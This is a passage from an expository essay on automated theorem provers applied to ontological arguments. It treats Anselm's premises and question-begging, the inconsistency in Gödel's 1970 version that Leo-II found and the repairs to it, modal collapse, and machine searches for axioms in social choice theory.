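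Vestrucci then proposes a different kind of diagonal reading. It uses a table with a row and a column for every conceivable thing, and a 1 wherever the thing in the row is greater than the thing in the column. The diagonal contains only zeros, since nothing is greater than itself. Changing them all to ones gives a row that is not in the table. Vestrucci takes this to be God's row and infers that God both belongs and does not belong among conceivable things. But the construction shows only that nothing in the table is greater than everything in it, itself included, and Anselm's definition does not require God to be greater than himself.

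### Where the other premises went

The short proof is not the one that Prover9 found. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017), in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, trace the machine's proof to flaws in their encoding. Prover9 has no definite descriptions, so they had introduced a name for God with the following axiom:

```
Is_the(g,none_greater).
```

This means that *g* is the one thing such that nothing greater is conceivable. On paper, they had introduced the name "God" only after using Premise 1 and connectedness to prove that exactly one thing fits the description. Prover9 takes all its assumptions at once, including the definition of God, which already implies that exactly one thing fits. It therefore did not need Premise 1 or connectedness.

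According to John Rushby's *Mechanized Analysis of Reconstructions of Anselm's Ontological Argument* (2016), Paweł Garbacz had made this criticism in 2012. Rushby, a computer scientist, became interested in Anselm through work on assurance cases, which use evidence to argue that a system is safe. He uses PVS, a proof assistant that does not accept a phrase such as "the greatest being" until the user has proved that there is exactly one such being. That proof uses Premise 1 and connectedness.

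In their corrected encoding, Oppenheimer and Zalta dropped the name *g* and rewrote Premise 2 to mean that if no existing thing is the only thing that fits the description, then for anything that is the only thing that fits, something greater is conceivable. Prover9 then needed all three premises, and small countermodels show why. Suppose there is only one object and it is not conceivable. Connectedness is trivially true because there is only one object, and Premise 2 is trivially true because nothing fits the description, but the conclusion is false. Or suppose there are two conceivable things, neither of which exists in reality or is greater than the other. Both fit the description, so Premise 1 is true. But neither is the *only* thing that fits, so Premise 2 is again trivially true and the conclusion is false.

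Oppenheimer and Zalta consider this encoding more faithful to their 1991 argument, but in one respect it is less faithful. If nothing fits the description, the original Premise 2 is false, while the new one is true. The original premise therefore proves the conclusion by itself, and the new one does not.

| Version | If nothing fits the description | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prover9, first encoding | The definition of God rules this out | Premise 2 and the definition |
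| Prover9, corrected encoding | Premise 2 is trivially true | All three premises |
| Isabelle/HOL (Blumson) | "Something is greater than *d*" is false | Premise 2 |
| PVS (Rushby) | PVS does not accept the description | All three premises |

The number of premises Anselm's argument needs therefore depends on how the person encoding it treats a description that nothing fits. A prover can work out the consequences of each treatment, but choosing between them requires judgments about language and about what Anselm meant.

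### Does Premise 2 assume the conclusion?

If God exists in reality, Premise 2 is true because its "if" clause is false. The short proof shows the converse, that Premise 2 implies God's existence, so the two are equivalent in the 1991 logic. Blumson verified both directions in Isabelle and notes that an atheist might reject the premise as question-begging. Oppenheimer and Zalta had already conceded in 2011 that Premise 2 needs independent support, and that without such support "the simplified argument fails to demonstrate that God exists" (quoted in Vestrucci).

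Bringing back the other two premises does not remove the problem. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, proposes a formal test. A premise begs the question in the strict sense if it is equivalent to the conclusion, given the other premises. Rushby applies the test to a version of the 1991 argument in which Premise 2 covers all beings, so for any being that does not exist in reality, there is a greater one. Equivalently, any being with nothing greater than it exists in reality. Premise 1 supplies such a being, so the conclusion follows. Conversely, suppose the greatest being exists in reality. Any being that does not must then be a different one, and by connectedness the greatest being is greater than it. So the conclusion implies the premise, which Rushby credits Garbacz with noticing first.

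Oppenheimer and Zalta (2022), in *On Anselm’s Ontological Argument in Proslogion II*, answer their critics with a more refined version. As Vestrucci reports, its second premise is that for every *x*, if φ(*x*) and *x* does not exist in reality, then something greater than *x* is conceivable. With this premise, the argument again needs Premise 1 and connectedness. But φ(*x*) already implies that nothing greater than *x* is conceivable. The new premise therefore amounts to "everything that fits the description exists in reality", which is very close to the premise Rushby had objected to.

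Once the premise has this form, the proof does not depend on what the description means. Rushby had PVS prove a version of the conclusion without using the definition of God. The same proof would work for "the most perfect island", the example that Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo used to ridicule the argument. Rushby also found a model of one version; its beings are the natural numbers, and smaller numbers count as greater, so the being than which there is no greater is zero. Only numbers below four "exist in reality" in this model.

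Rushby's strict test nevertheless flags some good arguments. Suppose a witness saw someone leave the keys either in the kitchen or in the car. We search the car, don't find them, and conclude that they are in the kitchen. Given that they are not in the car, "in the kitchen or in the car" is equivalent to "in the kitchen", so the witness's statement begs the question by this test. Rushby accepts this verdict for arguments of the form "*p* or *q*; not *q*; therefore *p*". But the argument about the keys is good, because we had a reason to believe the witness before we knew where the keys were. In versions of Anselm's argument without a definite description, the test also flags the premise that some being has nothing greater than it, and Rushby agrees that only human judgment can clear that premise.

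A prover can therefore show that a premise is equivalent to the conclusion, but not whether anyone has a reason to accept the premise before accepting the conclusion. Ted Parent tried to supply such a reason for Premise 2, in an argument that Blumson checked in Isabelle. Parent assumes that something exists in reality, that God is conceivable, and that if either an existing or a nonexistent thing is God, it is the existing one. These assumptions imply Premise 2, but only if "conceivable" is an atomic predicate, so that "God is conceivable" implies that there is such a thing as God. Parent doubts this, because the largest positive integer is arguably conceivable, since we understand the phrase, yet there is no such number.

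Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter (2015) instead looked for a better premise. They read Anselm as meaning "something than which nothing is greater", not "the thing than which nothing is greater", so they did not need connectedness. They replaced Premise 2 with the claim that whatever exists in reality is greater than whatever does not, and added the premise that something exists in reality. The conclusion does not imply the replacement for Premise 2, so the replacement passes the strict test.

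Rushby still objects that the claim seems reverse-engineered, because after some routine steps in PVS, the statement left to prove is exactly an instance of it. Eder and Ramharter consider such complaints misguided, because the premises of any valid argument already contain its conclusion: "Logic cannot pull a rabbit out of the hat." Rushby replies that people should at least be able to accept the premises without seeing the conclusion in them.

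Unlike the original Premise 2, the new claim can be judged without thinking about God. The philosopher Douglas Walton objected that it seems to make a speck of dust greater than Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore. Eder and Ramharter were also dissatisfied with it because they did not think it captured Anselm's reasoning. Their next version, in higher-order logic, starts from a set of "greater-making" properties. One being is greater than another if it has all of the other's greater-making properties and at least one more. A further premise is that for any selection of these properties, some being in the understanding has exactly those. PVS confirmed that the argument is valid, but Richard Campbell rejects the further premise as false. Some greater-making properties may be incompatible, such as perfect justice, which requires exactly the deserved punishment, and perfect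 mercy, which may require less.

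## Finding contradictions and unwanted consequences: Gödel's argument

Critics of Anselm's argument dispute whether its premises are true and whether they beg the question, but nobody has derived a contradiction from them. Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, which he wrote down in 1970, did contain a contradiction, and a theorem prover found it in 2013.

Gödel had worked on the argument for decades. In spring 1970 he asked the logician Dana Scott to preserve some of his papers and keep them confidential. They included a very brief sketch of the argument. Scott presented a slightly modified version in a seminar anyway, and word of it spread quickly. A longer manuscript dated 1970 later turned up among Gödel's papers. It differs from Scott's version in one clause, which turned out to be very important. Benzmüller and Scott formalized this manuscript as closely as they could.

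### The axioms and the proof

The argument has one undefined term, "positive", which applies to properties. Gödel comments that he means it in a moral and aesthetic sense, but mostly he lays down axioms for it. P(F) means that the property F is positive, and ¬F is the property of not having F. The other terms have definitions:

```
F ⇒ H:     □∀y (F y → H y)
G x:       ∀F (P(F) → F x)
F Ess x:   ∀H (H x → (F ⇒ H))
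NE x:      ∀F (F Ess x → □∃y F y)
```

F necessarily implies H (F ⇒ H) if, at every accessible world, everything that has F also has H. A being is God-like (G) if it has every positive property. In the tradition of Leibniz, F is an essence of *x* if F necessarily implies every property *x* has. *x* has necessary existence (NE) if every essence of *x* is instantiated at every accessible world.

The table lists the axioms with Gödel's and Scott's labels. The names in the first column are only for convenience.

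| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Gödel | Scott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Of a property and its negation, exactly one is positive | P(¬F) ↔ ¬P(F) | Ax2a | A1 |
| Implication | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive | P(F) ∧ (F ⇒ H) → P(H) | Ax4 | A2 |
| Conjunction | Having two positive properties together is positive | P(F) ∧ P(H) → P(F ∧ H) | Ax1 | A3, which is simply P(G) |
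| Rigidity | Positive properties are necessarily positive | P(F) → □P(F) | Ax2b | A4 |
| Existence | Necessary existence is positive | P(NE) | Ax3 | A5 |

With some steps filled in from Scott's version, the proof goes as follows:

1. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Suppose *g* is God-like and has a property F. If F were not positive, ¬F would be, and *g* would have ¬F. So F is positive, and by Rigidity it is positive at every accessible world, where every God-like being therefore has it.
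2. If a God-like being exists, then necessarily one exists. A God-like being has necessary existence, because that is positive. So its essences are necessarily instantiated, and being God-like is one of them.
3. If a God-like being is possible, then necessarily one exists. By step 2, it is possible that a God-like being necessarily exists. The inference from "possibly, *p* is necessary" to "*p*" then shows that a God-like being exists, and step 2 applies again.
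4. Every positive property is possible. If nothing could have F, then F would necessarily imply every property, including ¬F. So if F were positive, ¬F would be positive too, which contradicts Opposites.
5. Being God-like is positive, because it amounts to having all the positive properties together. This requires more than the Conjunction axiom for two properties, but Gödel added in a footnote that the axiom holds "for any number of summands".
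6. By steps 4 and 5 a God-like being is possible, so by step 3 one necessarily exists.

Leibniz had complained that Anselm merely assumed God to be possible. Steps 4 and 5 are Gödel's answer.

### The contradiction

The problem is in the definition of essence, which doesn't require *x* itself to have the property F. A property, such as "not identical to itself", is empty if nothing could ever have it.

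1. The empty property necessarily implies every property, since there is never anything that has it and lacks another. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
2. If something had necessary existence, all its essences would be necessarily instantiated, so at every accessible world something would not be identical to itself. Nothing can have necessary existence, then.
3. It follows that necessary existence necessarily implies the empty property, again because there is never anything that has the one and lacks the other. Since necessary existence is positive, Implication makes the empty property positive.
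4. But the empty property necessarily implies its own negation, which is therefore positive too. This contradicts Opposites.

Step 2 assumes that at least one world is accessible. The weakest modal logic, K, does not guarantee this, but the axioms do. At a world from which no world is accessible, every statement that begins with "necessarily" is trivially true. Necessary existence would then necessarily imply every property, so every property would be positive, which contradicts Opposites. The contradiction therefore arises even in K, and choosing a different modal logic does not avoid it.

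The derivation needs only three axioms and the definitions of essence and necessary existence. It doesn't use Rigidity, Conjunction or the definition of "God-like". As in the toy example with five premises, every statement follows from the axioms, including both that God exists and that God does not.

The higher-order prover Leo-II found the contradiction, but people needed some time to be sure of it. *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2014) reported only that Gödel's original version "seems inconsistent". Leo-II took about 7.5 seconds when given just the axioms and definitions it needed, but ran out of time when given the complete list. A second prover, Satallax, failed on both. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2016) says that understanding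 and verifying the machine's proof was time-consuming. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had to reconstruct it in Isabelle before they could present it in a form that non-specialists can follow.

Kirchner and colleagues report that Leo-II's proof used the empty property, a property that nothing has, although it appears nowhere in Gödel's axioms. A prover that only matched expressions already in the problem with one another would have been unlikely to try it. Higher-order provers can also substitute simple properties for a variable without any sign that they will help, and the empty property is one of the simplest. A person wondering what the essence of Socrates is would be unlikely to consider a property that Socrates could not have.

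One person, the philosopher Robert Adams, did consider it. In an introduction to Gödel's manuscript published in 1995, he remarked that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of *x*, and that undesirable conclusions follow. He did not call this an inconsistency, but Benzmüller and Scott say he apparently recognized the problem and that Leo-II discovered it independently. They also mention that Annika Kanckos and Timo Lethen found the missing clause, which requires *x* to have its own essences, in some of Gödel's earlier notes. Gödel may therefore have left it out by accident in 1970, though nobody knows.

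The prover contributed less than "a machine refutes Gödel" suggests, since a careful reader had already found the odd essence and the repair is a clause Gödel had once written. But Adams's remark had not led anyone to announce a contradiction in the eighteen years before Leo-II derived one. The result is also almost certain, because a reader can check the four steps above without a computer and two proof assistants have accepted the derivation. The second was Lean. Benzmüller (2026) transferred the whole study to it with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as described in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*. A separate program compared 548 pairs of statements from the two versions of the study and found that the statements in each pair were identical.

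### Two repairs

Scott's version had avoided the contradiction all along. Scott thought it natural that a thing should have its own essences, so he added this to the definition without knowing that the argument needed it:

```
F Ess x:   F x ∧ ∀H (H x → (F ⇒ H))
```

The empty property is no longer an essence of anything, because nothing has it. Nitpick confirmed that the repaired axioms are consistent by finding a model with one world and one individual, which exists in that world and is God-like. The model has only two properties, one that the individual has and one that it lacks, and the first is positive. Such a small model does little to make the axioms plausible.

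Benzmüller and Scott also tried a repair that keeps Gödel's definition of essence but changes the notion of necessary implication, so that F ⇒ H also requires that F not be the empty property. The empty property then implies nothing, so it is not an essence of anything that has a property. Nitpick again found the model with a single God-like individual, but it also found a second model that they had not expected. The second model has one world and one individual, which does not exist at that world and is not God-like, and the only positive property is the empty one.

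In hindsight, it is easy to see why this model satisfies the axioms. Nothing exists at its only world, so no essence is instantiated there and nothing has necessary existence. Necessary existence is therefore the empty property, which the Existence axiom makes positive. In the original theory, Implication would turn this into a contradiction, but the repair exempts the empty property from Implication. Gödel's footnote rules the model out, because "any number of summands" includes zero. Read this way, the footnote makes the conjunction of no properties positive, and everything has that property. Someone who had only proved theorems from the repaired axioms might never have noticed that, without the footnote, those axioms allow a world in which nothing exists and only the empty property is positive.

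With the second repair's axioms, four provers reported proofs that a God-like being is possible. Isabelle's trusted methods could not rebuild any of these proofs, so Benzmüller and Scott marked the theorem as unverified. Benzmüller has since written short proofs of it in both Lean and Isabelle.

### Which modal logic the proof needs

Gödel's argument is usually stated in S5, and several philosophers have objected to it for that reason. But the argument needs only the symmetry condition of KB, and only at step 3. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo concluded that the criticism of S5 is "provably pointless". That seems too strong. The results answer objections to the other conditions of S5, but symmetry licenses the inference from "possibly, *p* is necessary" to "*p*", and a critic may have been objecting to that inference.

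Scott's version does need symmetry, so S4 is not enough either. Nitpick found a countermodel with the same pattern of accessibility as the earlier two-world example for S4, in which *a* is accessible from *b* but not the reverse. The only individual exists at *a*, where it is God-like, but not at *b*. At *a*, a God-like being necessarily exists. At *b*, it is therefore possible that one necessarily exists, but none exists there.

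For some related questions, the provers found no proof and Nitpick found no countermodel. Benzmüller and Scott could not determine whether step 3 holds in S4 for either repair of Gödel's axioms. They also could not determine whether the conclusion of Scott's version follows when the axiom P(G) is replaced with Gödel's Conjunction axiom for any number of properties. For the second repair, they could not tell whether any two essences of a thing must be equivalent, or even identical, though they expected so.

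Benzmüller mentioned these questions in a talk in July 2026 and suggested that current AI systems might help. Proofs for the S4 questions followed within a day. Benzmüller did not circulate them at first, because they seemed to rely on properties such as "being at world *w*", which the embedding in higher-order logic can express but the modal logic cannot. *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller, 2026) gives proofs that avoid such properties. The answer to all the open questions is yes, and the proofs need no condition on accessibility.

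The central proof assumes that no God-like being exists at some world *w* and derives a contradiction. It uses a collection of properties that is empty at worlds without a God-like being and includes both "God-like" and "not God-like" at worlds with one.

1. Where the collection is empty, everything trivially has all the properties in it. Elsewhere nothing does, since nothing is both God-like and not God-like. So the conjunction of the collection is the property "being such that no God-like being exists".
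2. At *w* the collection contains no properties, so it contains none that fail to be positive. The Conjunction axiom therefore makes the conjunction positive at *w*.
3. The conjunction necessarily implies "not God-like", so by Implication "not God-like" is positive.
4. But "God-like" is positive too, which contradicts Opposites.

A God-like being therefore exists at every world. The proof is correct, but it looks like a trick, and Benzmüller concedes that it is too easy to be convincing. It relies on counting the conjunction of no properties as a conjunction, which Gödel may not have intended. Benzmüller therefore restricted the axiom to collections with at least two different properties and proved the results again. The second repair needed another change for this to work, because the model with nothing in it satisfies the restricted axiom. Benzmüller had to remove the ban on the empty property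 from the Implication axiom and keep it only in the definition of essence.

Even the restriction makes little difference. Björn Lindheim, using AI agents built on Claude, showed that the restricted version and the other axioms together imply the unrestricted one, both with Scott's definition of essence and with the amended second repair. Benzmüller had been able to prove this only with properties like "being at world *w*". A different restriction does matter, because step 3 of Gödel's proof fails in S4 if the properties in the collection must be positive at all accessible worlds as well as at the current one. Benzmüller points out that nothing in the footnote suggests this condition, but the example shows that the answer to a precise question about S4 can depend on how one reads a few words in Gödel's footnote.

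The provers had failed because they did not find the collection that the new proof uses, whose condition itself refers to God-like beings and necessity. Benzmüller leaves open whether some simpler collection would work. By contrast, nearly every property that a proof had to supply in Benzmüller and Scott's study was a named property, the negation of another property, the empty property or the property that everything has. Provers can reach these by guessing, as Leo-II did with the empty property. In a benchmark made from the study, six provers together proved 232 of 294 theorems within a minute each, often without the intermediate lemmas that a person would use. They proved none of the ten statements on the list that had been open, although all ten are provable.

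### Unwanted consequences

Once a theory is consistent, a prover is just as useful for finding out what else follows from it. Benzmüller and Scott proved that there is only one God-like being. They called a being Evil-like if it has all the properties that are *not* positive, and proved that necessarily no such being exists. Then they rewrote Gödel's assumptions to apply to non-positive properties instead, and derived that an Evil-like being necessarily exists. This being has exactly the same properties as the God-like being in the original argument, so the two theorems differ only in which half of the properties is called "positive". This shows that the proof depends on the pattern of the axioms and not on the moral meaning of the word.

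The best-known unwanted consequence is modal collapse, which the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel first pointed out. It means that whatever is true is necessarily true:

```
p → □p
```

Suppose it is raining, and consider the property of being such that it is raining. Everything has this property when it rains, and nothing has it otherwise. A God-like being therefore has it now. By step 1 of Gödel's proof, being God-like necessarily implies every property a God-like being has, including this one. By step 6, a God-like being necessarily exists. So necessarily something has this property, which means that it is necessarily raining.

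Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had provers confirm the collapse. Satallax took about three seconds and Leo-II about eighteen, but both needed theorems already proved and could not derive the collapse from the axioms alone. They note that the collapse can even be read as an argument against free will. It also removes much of the point of Gödel's argument, because in S5 "necessarily, God exists" is then equivalent to "God exists".

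Unlike the contradiction, modal collapse does not show that anything has gone wrong. The model with a single God-like individual has only one possible world, so it satisfies modal collapse trivially. In 2014, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo called modal collapse probably the most fundamental criticism of Gödel's argument. In 2025, Benzmüller and Scott thought it reasonable to assume that Gödel wanted it, citing Srećko Kovač, who argues for this from Gödel's own texts. The theorem had not changed in between. What Gödel wanted is a question about his writings, and whether everything happens necessarily is an old question in metaphysics. A reader who thinks today could have been dry has a reason to reject at least one axiom, but the prover cannot determine which one.

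It can narrow down the choice, though. Some philosophers blame modal collapse on the assumption that every condition defines a property, which allows "being such that it is raining" to count as one. Others, such as C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting, changed Gödel's definitions or his notion of a positive property. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and his co-author Gomes recently argued that such changes give something up, because the collapse follows from the structure of the argument. Gödel's positive properties form an ultrafilter. They include the property that everything has but not the one that nothing has, and exactly one of each property and its negation. They also include any property that follows from a positive one, and the conjunction of any two positive ones. According to Odifreddi and Gomes, any theory that describes positive properties in this way and identifies God as what generates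 them leads to modal collapse.

Benzmüller (2026) refutes this in *Demodalising Gödel's God?* with a small countermodel. It has two worlds, each accessible from itself and the other, and one individual that exists at both. At each world, the positive properties are exactly those that the individual has there. They form an ultrafilter, and the individual is God-like at both worlds. If it rains at only one world, then it rains there but not necessarily, so modal collapse fails. Nitpick found the model, and Benzmüller then wrote it out in Isabelle and proved that it has these features, so the result does not depend on trusting Nitpick.

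Two of Scott's axioms fail in this model. Rigidity fails because "being such that it is raining" is positive at the rainy world but not at the dry one. Existence fails because necessary existence is not positive at either world. At the rainy world, "being such that it is raining" is an essence of the individual, but nothing has this property at the dry world. The individual therefore lacks necessary existence as Gödel defined it, even though it exists at both worlds. At the dry world, "being such that it is not raining" has the same effect. The collapse, however, depends only on Rigidity. Benzmüller proves that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter at every world, then Rigidity and modal collapse are equivalent. The collapse implies Rigidity because it makes whatever is positive necessarily positive. Conversely, if it is raining at some world, then everything there is such that it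 is raining, so this property is positive there. By Rigidity, it is also positive at every accessible world. But the property would be empty at a dry world, and the empty property is never positive, so it rains at every accessible world.

Odifreddi and Gomes could reply that they regard Rigidity as part of the structure they meant, and Benzmüller acknowledges that the disagreement comes down to this. That is a much narrower question than whether Gödel's conception of God rules out contingency. Anyone who wants to keep the ultrafilter and avoid the collapse has to hold that a property can be positive at one world and not at another. This is easy to accept for "being such that it is raining" but harder for justice or wisdom, which Gödel would presumably have counted as positive in every possible world.

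## Searching through alternative axioms

Anyone who rejects modal collapse has to change one of Gödel's axioms or definitions, and there are many possible changes. Testing them seems well suited to a machine, because a prover can check whether God's existence still follows and a model finder can look for a model in which the collapse fails. In the work on Gödel's argument, people chose almost all the changes and programs tested them. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of several people, programs have searched through whole lists of axioms on their own.

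### Three ways to avoid modal collapse

In Scott's version, "being such that it is raining" is positive whenever it rains, because Opposites requires either this property or its negation to be positive.

C. Anthony Anderson kept only half of Opposites: if a property is positive, its negation is not. "Being such that it is raining" and its negation can now both fail to be positive. The conclusion no longer follows from the weaker axiom alone, so Anderson also strengthened two definitions:

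```
G x:      ∀F (P(F) ↔ □F x)
F Ess x:  ∀H (□H x ↔ (F ⇒ H))
```

A being is God-like if the properties it has necessarily are exactly the positive ones. A property F is an essence of *x* if the properties F necessarily implies are exactly those *x* has necessarily. A God-like being can therefore have the property of being such that it is raining without having it necessarily.

Melvin Fitting instead applied positivity only to the extensions of properties. A property's extension at a world is the set of things that have the property there. At a rainy world, everything has the property of being such that it is raining, so the extension of that property is the set of everything. A God-like being necessarily belongs to this set, but that does not imply that it is necessarily raining, because the set has the same members whatever the weather.

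In *Computer-Supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019), Benzmüller and Fuenmayor checked both versions in Isabelle. The provers derived the conclusion, and in both cases Nitpick found a countermodel to modal collapse that has two worlds and one individual.

The logician Petr Hájek first proposed restricting which conditions define properties, and later changed the axioms too. One of his revised versions merges Anderson's half of Opposites with Implication into a single axiom: if a positive property necessarily implies F, then the negation of F is not positive.

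### A dispute about redundant axioms

Anderson's version still contained the Rigidity and Existence axioms, and Anderson and Hájek disagreed about whether it needed them. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo used provers to settle the question in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*. They call an axiom redundant if the other axioms imply it, and superfluous if the other axioms are enough to prove that a God-like being necessarily exists. A superfluous axiom may still add something to the theory, but the proof doesn't need it.

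Hájek had claimed that the Existence and Rigidity axioms were both redundant. Anderson and Michael Gettings replied that this was true only if the same individuals exist at every world, which Anderson did not intend his theory to assume. Hájek apparently accepted the reply and used both axioms in his next version. But the provers showed that his original claim was correct. Existence follows from the other axioms even in K, and Rigidity follows if accessibility is symmetric and transitive, whether or not different individuals exist at different worlds.

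The case of Existence takes only a few steps:

1. At every world, any existing thing that is God-like exists. So being God-like necessarily implies existing. Being God-like is positive, so by Implication existing is positive too.
2. A God-like being has every positive property necessarily, so it exists at every accessible world.
3. Let F be an essence of this being. F necessarily implies itself, so by Anderson's definition the being has F necessarily. At every accessible world, then, something that exists there has F.
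4. Every God-like being therefore has necessary existence, and Implication makes necessary existence positive.

Step 1 is trivial only because "everything" in the Implication axiom covers just the things that exist at each world. Anderson remarked in a footnote that only the conclusion and the definition of essence need this reading, and that all other quantifiers could also range over merely possible individuals. In this mixed version, Existence no longer follows from the other axioms. Nitpick also found a countermodel to the conclusion, so this version of the argument is invalid.

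Benzmüller and colleagues also tested three of Hájek's own versions. In the version with the merged axiom, Rigidity and Existence are superfluous but not redundant, which Hájek had not noticed. Another version assumes that "being God-like and actually existing" is positive, and Nitpick found a model of it in which being God-like is not positive. The tools could not determine the status of the original Existence axiom in the third version.

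All these questions came from the published dispute. The programs checked each side's answers, which was useful because both sides had apparently settled on the wrong answer.

### What Anderson's and Fitting's versions share

Anderson weakened an axiom and Fitting changed the kind of thing that can be positive, so their versions look quite different. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor compared them using ultrafilters, which Odifreddi and Gomes later applied to Gödel's argument. A filter is like an ultrafilter, except that it may contain neither a property nor its negation. For example, Alice's properties form an ultrafilter. The properties she shares with Bob form a filter, but if only Alice is tall, this filter is not an ultrafilter, because it contains neither "tall" nor "not tall".

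The positive properties in Scott's version form an ultrafilter at every world. In Anderson's version they need not, as Nitpick showed with a countermodel containing two worlds and one individual. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor then "froze" each property by replacing it with the property of belonging to its extension, the set of individuals that have it at the current world. At a rainy world, "being such that it is raining" becomes "belonging to the set of everything", which is positive even in Anderson's version. The provers showed that the properties whose frozen counterparts are positive do form an ultrafilter. So do the positive sets in Fitting's version. Anderson and Fitting had thus both kept the ultrafilter for extensions and given it up for properties that vary between worlds.

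This is enough to avoid modal collapse but not necessary, as the 2026 countermodel to Odifreddi and Gomes shows. The provers did most of the proofs in the comparison automatically, although the proof of modal collapse in Scott's version needed a little human help. But there would have been nothing to prove if Benzmüller and Fuenmayor had not chosen ultrafilters as the standard of comparison and defined the frozen properties.

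### Simplifying Gödel's argument

The comparison suggested assuming from the start that the positive properties form an ultrafilter, which Scott's axioms imply. Benzmüller tried this in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020) and found that most of the other axioms became unnecessary. Further experiments led to the version in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller, 2022).

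| Version | Assumptions about positive properties | No longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scott | Opposites, Implication, Conjunction, Rigidity, Existence | |
| Ultrafilter | They form an ultrafilter; Implication; Conjunction | Opposites, Rigidity, Existence, the definitions of essence and necessary existence, symmetric accessibility |
| Filter | The empty property is not positive; whatever a positive property implies, in fact or necessarily, is positive; Conjunction | The requirement that one of each property and its negation be positive |
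| 2022 | The empty property is not positive; whatever a positive property in fact implies is positive; being God-like is positive | Necessary implication, Conjunction |

At each stage, Sledgehammer looked for a proof, and Nitpick looked for a model of the axioms and a countermodel to modal collapse. For the filter version, several provers reported a proof within a second. Benzmüller decided what to try next, and says his account omits various "eureka or frustration steps". In 2022 he suggested that future work could investigate whether such simplification can be fully automated.

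The final version has a very short proof. One property "in fact implies" another at a world if everything there that has the first also has the second. Suppose nothing is God-like at some world. Then being God-like in fact implies the empty property there, because no God-like thing there lacks it. Being God-like is positive, so the empty property is positive too, which contradicts the first axiom. So a God-like being exists at every world. The proof works in K, and Nitpick found a two-world model of the axioms in which modal collapse fails.

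In the simplified argument, the same proof works for any property, so anyone who calls a property positive has already accepted that something has it. In Gödel's argument, Implication concerns necessary implication, so it shows only that positive properties are *possible*, and the rest of the argument is needed to establish actual existence. The principle about what properties in fact imply is also a theorem of Scott's version, but Benzmüller's derivation of it uses the theorem that God exists, and the alternative derivation uses modal collapse. The simplified argument thus tries to prove that God exists from a premise that Gödel's followers could accept because they had already proved that God exists.

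Another of the 2020 variants has only one axiom, that the properties in fact implied by being God-like form a filter. According to a footnote, the only essential requirement is that being God-like is not the empty property, so the axiom assumes that a God-like being exists.

Benzmüller asked whether the simplified theory was really what Gödel had in mind and suggested that the simplifications may go too far. One possible remedy is a stricter notion of implication, under which the empty property would not imply everything. But nothing prevents a program that searches only for fewer and simpler axioms from assuming the conclusion, so someone has to decide which simplifications leave a worthwhile argument.

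### Arrow's theorem with two voters

In social choice theory, the axioms are conditions on voting rules. A rule in Kenneth Arrow's sense takes every voter's ranking of the options and returns one ranking for the group. Arrow proved that with at least two voters and three options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks *a* above *b*, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's order of *a* and *b* depends only on how each voter orders *a* and *b*.
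- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose ranking the group always adopts.

A result of this kind is called an impossibility theorem. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, gave a new proof of Arrow's theorem. They first showed by hand that any rule meeting the conditions can be turned into a rule for fewer options or fewer voters that also meets them. To remove an option, one puts it at the bottom of every voter's ranking, applies the rule and deletes the option from the result. To remove a voter, one makes that voter copy another. Both changes clearly preserve unanimity and independence. It is harder to show that some choice of option, or of voters, leaves a rule without a dictator. Repeating these steps leads to two voters and three options, so if no rule meets the conditions in that case, none does in any larger one.

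Three options can be ranked in 6 ways, so two voters can submit 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of rankings, called profiles. A rule assigns one of the 6 rankings to each profile as the group's ranking, so there are 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. A computer that checked a billion rules every second would need over 300 billion years to check them all.

Fortunately, the conditions rule out almost all of them at once. Independence means that the group's order of two options depends only on which of the two each voter prefers, so each pair has four cases. With three pairs, a rule consists of 12 yes-or-no decisions, which leaves 4,096 candidates. Unanimity settles half of these decisions, so only 64 candidates remain, and most of those sometimes produce a circle in which the group prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

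Tang and Lin's program avoided this calculation by filling in the group ranking for one profile after another and backing up whenever it had violated a condition. In less than a second, it found exactly two rules that satisfy unanimity and independence, one with voter 1 as dictator and the other with voter 2. Tang and Lin also translated the three conditions into a formula for a SAT solver, which found them contradictory in under a second.

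Tang and Lin then removed unanimity and had the program list every rule that satisfies independence alone. There were 94, few enough to inspect individually. Two are dictatorships, and two always reverse one voter's ranking. Each of the other 90 produces at most two different group rankings, and if there are two, they differ only in the order of one pair. Tang and Lin conjectured that any rule satisfying independence behaves in one of these ways on every set of three options. They proved this with another induction, and the new theorem implies Arrow's.

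*Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, a 2014 commentary on this work, calls the new proofs of old theorems the less interesting part of the work, since some existing proofs are more insightful. But it notes that the new theorem was, as far as its authors knew, the only one of Arrow's type to assume only independence. People saw the pattern in the 94 examples that the program supplied.

### Twenty axioms and a million combinations

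Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, automated the choice of axioms as well. They studied how a person who ranks individual objects should rank sets of them, if she will receive one object from the set but has no idea which. Suppose the objects are gold, silver and bronze medals, and nothing. Four of the axioms that researchers had proposed are:

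- **Simple dominance:** {gold} is better than {gold, silver}, which is better than {silver}.
- **Independence:** if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both does not reverse the order.
- **Simple uncertainty aversion:** {silver} is better than {gold, bronze}.
- **Simple top monotonicity:** {gold, bronze} is better than {silver, bronze}.

Dominance applies to any two objects in the same way, and the last two axioms apply to any three. All four sound reasonable for a cautious person, but they contradict one another:

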